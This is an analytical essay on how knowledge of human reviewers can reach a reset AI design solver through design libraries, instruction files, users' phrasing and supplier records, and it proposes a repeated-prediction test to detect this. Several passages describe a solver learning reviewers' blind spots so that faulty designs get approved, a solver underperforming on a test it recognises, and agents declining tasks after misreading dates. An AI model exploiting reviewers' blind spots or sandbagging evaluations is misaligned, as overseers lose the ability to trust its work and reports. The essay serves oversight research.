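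The restriction also limits what people can use an oracle for. In *Contest*, Armstrong (2019) offered $1,000 for good questions to ask such oracles, and acknowledged that users can't ask whatever they like or hold a long discussion to clarify what they mean. This matters less for a solver that receives a form and returns eight designs than for a chatbot.

### What a ban costs

Developers say that user data makes their models better. Anthropic expects it to improve coding, analysis and reasoning, and to make its detection of harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations. Anthropic gave these reasons when asking users for their data, and included no measurements. Cursor measured a gain, but only in how users reacted to the code.

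Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) describes a "contributor tier" that makes Meta's coding product much cheaper for developers who let the company use their work to improve its models. A Meta executive said that a "meaningful double digit" percentage of coders choose it. The discount suggests that Meta sees value in this data, although it may also be trying to win customers.

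The circuit firm would lose least where a simulator can replace its engineers, because the firm can generate as many circuits as it likes and score them for power draw and timing without deployment data. For qualities such as ease of maintenance, where the engineers' opinions are the only measure, a ban on signals would stop the solver from improving through use. A ban on text from earlier versions would forbid the method Corrêa and colleagues used to improve their model's planning, even though a program had checked every plan.

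A ban that keeps the engineers' reports out of training would also lose the firm their corrections. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 designs are faulty, and the engineers notice 80 of the faulty ones and approve everything else. They approve 920 designs, of which 900, or 97.8 per cent, are good. If the firm could use the reports to fix those 80 faults properly, 980 designs would be good, and the 20 faulty ones they missed would still get through.

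But training on the complaints themselves may not fix the faults. Suppose half of the 80 became good designs and the other half acquired faults that the engineers don't notice. The engineers would then approve all 1,000 designs, but only 94 per cent would be good. The complaints would also stop if all 80 became good, so the firm couldn't tell from its engineers which had happened.

The firm could keep most of the benefit with a limited exception to the ban. When an engineer reports a fault, a colleague reproduces it in the simulator and writes a test for it. The solver then trains on the simulator's score and never receives the report. Some information about the engineers still reaches the solver, because the list of tests shows which faults they notice. The firm can reduce this by adding tests for faults nobody has reported, which it needs anyway to find the 20 faults its engineers miss.

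## What can still carry knowledge of people when the model keeps nothing?

Even if the circuit firm resets its solver perfectly, keeps no memory of any user and adopts all five rules of the strictest retraining ban, information about people can still reach a later episode through any of four changes outside the solver: finished designs accumulate, staff rewrite the project's instructions, engineers get better at making requests, and suppliers record what the firm orders.

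Design files and instructions belong to the starting state. If $\theta$ stands for the weights and $E_t$ for the standing files in month $t$, then

$$I(H; \theta, E_t) = I(H; \theta) + I(H; E_t \mid \theta)$$

The reset and the ban keep the first term constant. The second term can grow whenever someone edits a file. Engineers' wording and replies from outside services enter later, as part of the episode's input.

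### Finished work

In *Quine* (2026), AI agents run as ordinary computer processes. When its process ends, an agent loses its working memory, but its files remain and serve as long-term memory for later agents. A coding agent leaves code behind, and the firm's solver leaves designs in a shared library, which it consults so that new boards fit with old ones.

In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how closely coding agents follow existing code. Four agents added a feature to a small web application. The feature could take either of two forms that worked equally well, such as storing an ID as a number or as text. Without existing examples, the agents chose the same form in 359 of 360 runs. When the researchers rewrote all the existing files to use the opposite form, the agents switched to it, again in 359 of 360 runs. Agents adopted the form used in three examples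 96 per cent of the time when those examples were in the part of the program being extended, compared with 4 per cent when they were in a similar part next to it.

An arbitrary choice by one person can therefore shape later episodes through as few as three files. The experiment doesn't show that the agents inferred anything about that person, since they could copy the choice without doing so. But if engineers resemble the chess players described earlier, their choices still contain clues to their blind spots.

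The firm could stop old designs from carrying this knowledge by hiding them, but the solver would then probably fall back on its own defaults. Its work would be less consistent with the old designs, and people want consistency. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025) found that some users tell agents to put the style of the surrounding code above general style guides. A written rule sacrifices less consistency. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, a rule that took priority over the existing code produced working code in the desired form in 59 of 60 runs, compared with none without guidance. However, someone has to notice the habit before writing a rule against it, and the rule then becomes another standing instruction.

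### Instructions that staff rewrite

*Beyond the Prompt* (2025) explains that developers put what an agent should know into files that it reads every time it runs. These files have a strong influence, and *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, receives them with a notice that they override its default behaviour. Companies can also put such knowledge in system prompts and tool descriptions.

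Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, examined 3,387 such files from 1,000 software projects. On average across four file formats, 81 per cent contained dos and don'ts and 53 per cent rules on code style. The typical file with a recorded editing history had a single author, so it may reflect one person's tastes.

People's reactions can enter these files through a loop that *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) recommends. A reviewer criticises an agent's code, someone turns the criticism into a general rule, and every later session loads that rule. It is unclear how much of a typical file comes from this loop. In *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026), 78 per cent of 99 surveyed developers said they changed rules to correct an AI system's mistakes, but in project histories,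 only 6 per cent of the rule changes with a clear reason were corrections. These figures can both be right if most developers make such corrections only occasionally.

The closest real parallel to the circuit firm is Kleene, a system at the Japanese company GA technologies that turns code reviewers' comments into standing rules (Asada, Nakasaka et al., 2026, *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*). Before drafting a rule, Kleene hides the comment and has a model review the same code up to three times. It is designed to keep the comment only if the model never makes the same point. This avoids useless rules and also selects the judgements that the model could not have supplied itself, which is the information that $I(H; E_t \mid \theta)$ measures.

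Kleene's reviewing agents start without any conversation history and read the rules afresh. The researchers traced 180 cases in which a comment based on one of these rules was followed by a recorded fix to other code. In 122 of them, the person running the later session had neither written nor commented on the code in the original review. The rules give colleagues the reviewers' judgement mixed with the model's additions. In 12 rules that the researchers examined closely, later comments relied on 56 clauses. Only 2 of these were explicit in the original reviews, while 38 added to something a reviewer had written and 16 had no source that the researchers could find.

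An instruction file can describe a person fairly accurately and still be of little use. In *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?*, Huang, Du and Lan (2026) generated files about 13 developers from the developers' past sessions with coding agents. Two annotators found at least weak support in those sessions for about 87 per cent of the claims they checked. The researchers then replayed other tasks with simulated developers, and a model scored the results out of 100.

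| Instruction file given to the agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 65.3 |
| Based on the same developer | 67.6 |
| Based on another developer | 67.8 |
| Based on all developers | 68.4 |

A developer's own file worked no better than a stranger's, except on 12 tasks for which the developer had at least six related past sessions, where it scored 8.9 points higher. This small result suggests that personal knowledge becomes useful when someone keeps doing similar work, as the firm's engineers do. The scores measure how well agents completed tasks, not whether the files would help an agent predict what a developer approves of.

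### What it costs to control the instructions

The firm could freeze its instructions, but they would go out of date. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* describes a file that still directed agents to update a document for 24 days after the document was deleted. In an experiment, one agent rewrote working code to match an outdated file. Emptying the file can also make a model miss problems. Asada and colleagues tested a reviewing model on ten code changes, each with a problem that their rules covered. The model fully identified three of the problems without the rules and all ten with them.

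Reviewing every edit takes a lot of staff time. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) reports that 78 per cent of AI-written changes to instruction files still needed a person to make the final judgement. Human approval can also carry knowledge of people. In *CANNBot-CAKE* (2026), an agent studies past test runs and proposes changes to a shared code repository. Maintainers decide which to accept, and the accepted changes affect all later agents. If the circuit firm's reviewers ruled on 200 such proposals in a year, their decisions could carry up to 200 bits of information, some of it about what the reviewers tend to approve.

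Old instructions are hard to remove because people forget why they are there. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, tracked 247,694 instructions in 1,867 projects. The average file more than tripled in length over its lifetime, and older instructions were less likely to be deleted. Only 0.9 per cent of instructions recorded a reason. In a simulation, AI maintainers who wrote down their reasons ended with files 1 per cent longer than a reference version, compared with 211 per cent for those who didn't. The agents doing the tasks never saw the recorded reasons. The circuit firm could likewise record which engineer's complaint led to a rule, in notes that its staff can see but the solver can't.

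Another option is to replace written rules with automatic checks. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, studied the rules in a personal collection of documents that AI agents edited daily. In one test, agents left outdated counts in the documents in all three runs without a check, but corrected them in both runs they completed with one. Such a check reveals a preference to the solver only when the solver violates it, but it works only for requirements that a program can test.

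### What users learn

After a reset erases what the solver has stored about an engineer, the engineer still remembers how the solver responds. An engineer who has learned that the phrase "keep it simple" produces designs worth picking will use it again, so the next episode begins with wording that earlier answers helped to select.

Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied about 140,000 chatbot sessions by 7,955 people between April 2023 and May 2024, separating how people asked from what they asked for. Users settled on a way of asking within a few sessions, and phrases from their early sessions were 5 to 50 times as likely to recur. People began experimenting again when they switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. These are correlations, but they suggest that an engineer's phrasing mostly reflects early experience with a solver, and that a new version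 may weaken the habit.

Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The largest change was that users more often implied the action they wanted instead of stating it, a shift of 14.9 percentage points. They suggest that users have learned how much the system can infer, although ChatGPT also improved over that period. An implied request may contain fewer clues about its author, but it gives the system more reason to infer what that person wants.

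A form with fixed fields would remove users' phrasing, but the values they enter could still reflect what they have learned about the solver. If an engineer has found that the solver's boards come out 10 per cent too long, a request for 45 millimetres may mean that the real limit is about 50. The firm could keep most of this knowledge out of the requests by having someone who has never used the solver fill in the form from the product's requirements, but that would take extra staff time and lose the engineer's skill in getting good designs.

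### Records held by other services

A model that keeps nothing may still call services that keep extensive records of their users. A parts supplier might rank its search results by what the firm bought before, and a simulator might save each engineer's settings. Ding and colleagues count credentials, permissions and unfinished commitments, such as a half-completed purchase, among the things that persist after an agent's task ends. Kleene's agents start without conversation history but draw on outside sources while they work. Asada and colleagues studied Kleene's rule files, so their study doesn't show how much information about people came from those sources.

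Even the order of search results can carry enough information to identify one of the firm's 200 engineers. That takes about 7.6 bits, and ten parts can be arranged in $10!$ ways, which allows up to $\log_2(10!)$, or about 21.8 bits. The firm could remove this information by sorting the results by part number before the solver sees them. The solver would then have to search longer for a suitable part, and the choice of which ten parts to return could still depend on past orders.

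A new anonymous account for each episode would help more, but the firm would lose its negotiated prices and the ability to track orders. Bhattarai and Vu propose attaching a security label to each piece of information and having a separate program, not a language model, check the label before the information moves. The firm could use these labels to keep one engineer's order history out of another's episodes. But the labels would have to be right, and a supplier's ranking has no label showing whose purchases shaped it.

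### One engineer's habit over a year

In January, one of the firm's four motor-controller specialists adds three designs to a new folder in the shared library. Each has a summary page with power draw and timing but no temperatures, which this engineer never looks at. The solver reads the folder whenever someone needs a motor controller, and copies the layout of the summary pages.

In July, a colleague asks an AI system to draft project instructions from recent designs, then edits the draft. In the *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* survey, this was the most common way of creating rules. The new file contains the line "Limit summaries to power draw and timing." From then on, every engineer's episodes begin with that line.

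Suppose the firm runs 10,000 episodes, spread evenly over that year, and 200 of them are for motor controllers. If the solver behaves like the agents in *Precedent or Intent?*, the habit appears in about 270 of the 5,000 episodes before July and about 4,900 of the 5,000 after. The rates come from code, so this only illustrates how a written rule can spread a habit that had been mostly confined to one folder.

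A design that overheats is now more likely to be approved, because no reviewer sees its temperature. The solver can also infer from its instructions that the reviewers probably don't see temperatures. The engineer leaves the firm in October, but the line stays because nobody remembers why it is there. In December the model's weights are the same as in January, so an auditor who examines only the model will find no change.

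### A proposal for a repeated-prediction test

The firm could look for what still carries knowledge of people by checking whether its standing files make its reviewers easier to predict. This test is only a proposal, and no one has reported trying it.

1. The firm prepares a fixed set of specifications with eight designs each. Some designs contain planted faults, such as overheating.
2. Its engineers pick a design for each specification. The firm keeps the tasks and picks out of all files that the solver can read.
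3. Every month, a fresh copy of the solver receives the same tasks, along with the library and instructions it would receive in ordinary work.
4. The solver gives the probability that the reviewer picked each design.

Let $y_i$ be the actual pick for task $i$, and let $q_t(y_i)$ be the probability the solver gives it with the files from month $t$. The average gain since the start, in bits per pick, is

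$$G_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{q_t(y_i)}{q_0(y_i)}$$

If the solver gave each actual pick a probability of 0.25 with the original files and gives it 0.5 with the current ones, the gain is one bit per pick. A gain means the current files contain something more that helps the solver predict the picks. This may be engineering knowledge rather than knowledge of people, because better technical notes also help a solver recognise the designs that good engineers choose. Comparisons like those in Huang and colleagues' study could help to separate the two.

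| Files the solver receives | Whose picks it predicts | What a rise would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| None | The firm's engineers | A faulty reset or a leak in the test |
| Current files | The firm's engineers | An open carrier |
| Current files | Engineers at another firm | Engineering knowledge or widely shared tastes |

If the gain rises for the firm's own engineers but not for outsiders, the files probably contain knowledge of the firm's engineers. The firm could then remove files one at a time to find the source. It should also remove them in groups, because if two files contain the same clue, removing only one would make no difference.

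The test should be cheap to repeat, since Hassanzadeh Aliabadi ran 30 replays of past tasks in ten minutes for about $3.55. In that study, the agents read the current date from the computer's clock, concluded that old deadlines were close and declined some of the tasks, so the firm would need to set the clock to the same date for every run. It would also need enough tasks for a precise estimate. If the solver names the right design 40 per cent of the time, the standard error is about 5 percentage points with 100 picks and 1.5 with 1,000.

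The fixed tasks would miss what engineers learn about phrasing. To detect that, the firm could have the engineers rewrite some of the specifications in their own words each month. A test cut off from the network would also miss what outside services contribute, but live calls would add the test itself to those services' records. The firm would need fresh picks to see whether the solver is keeping up with changes in the engineers' tastes, since fixed picks can't show this. However, fresh picks might also become easier to predict because the engineers have grown used to the solver's designs.

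A flat result wouldn't prove that none of the carriers conveys knowledge of people. The files might contain clues that only a later solver could use. A solver might also predict less well than it can, especially if it recognises the test. And the test covers only some choices, so it would miss a blind spot for electrical noise if none of the planted faults involved noise.
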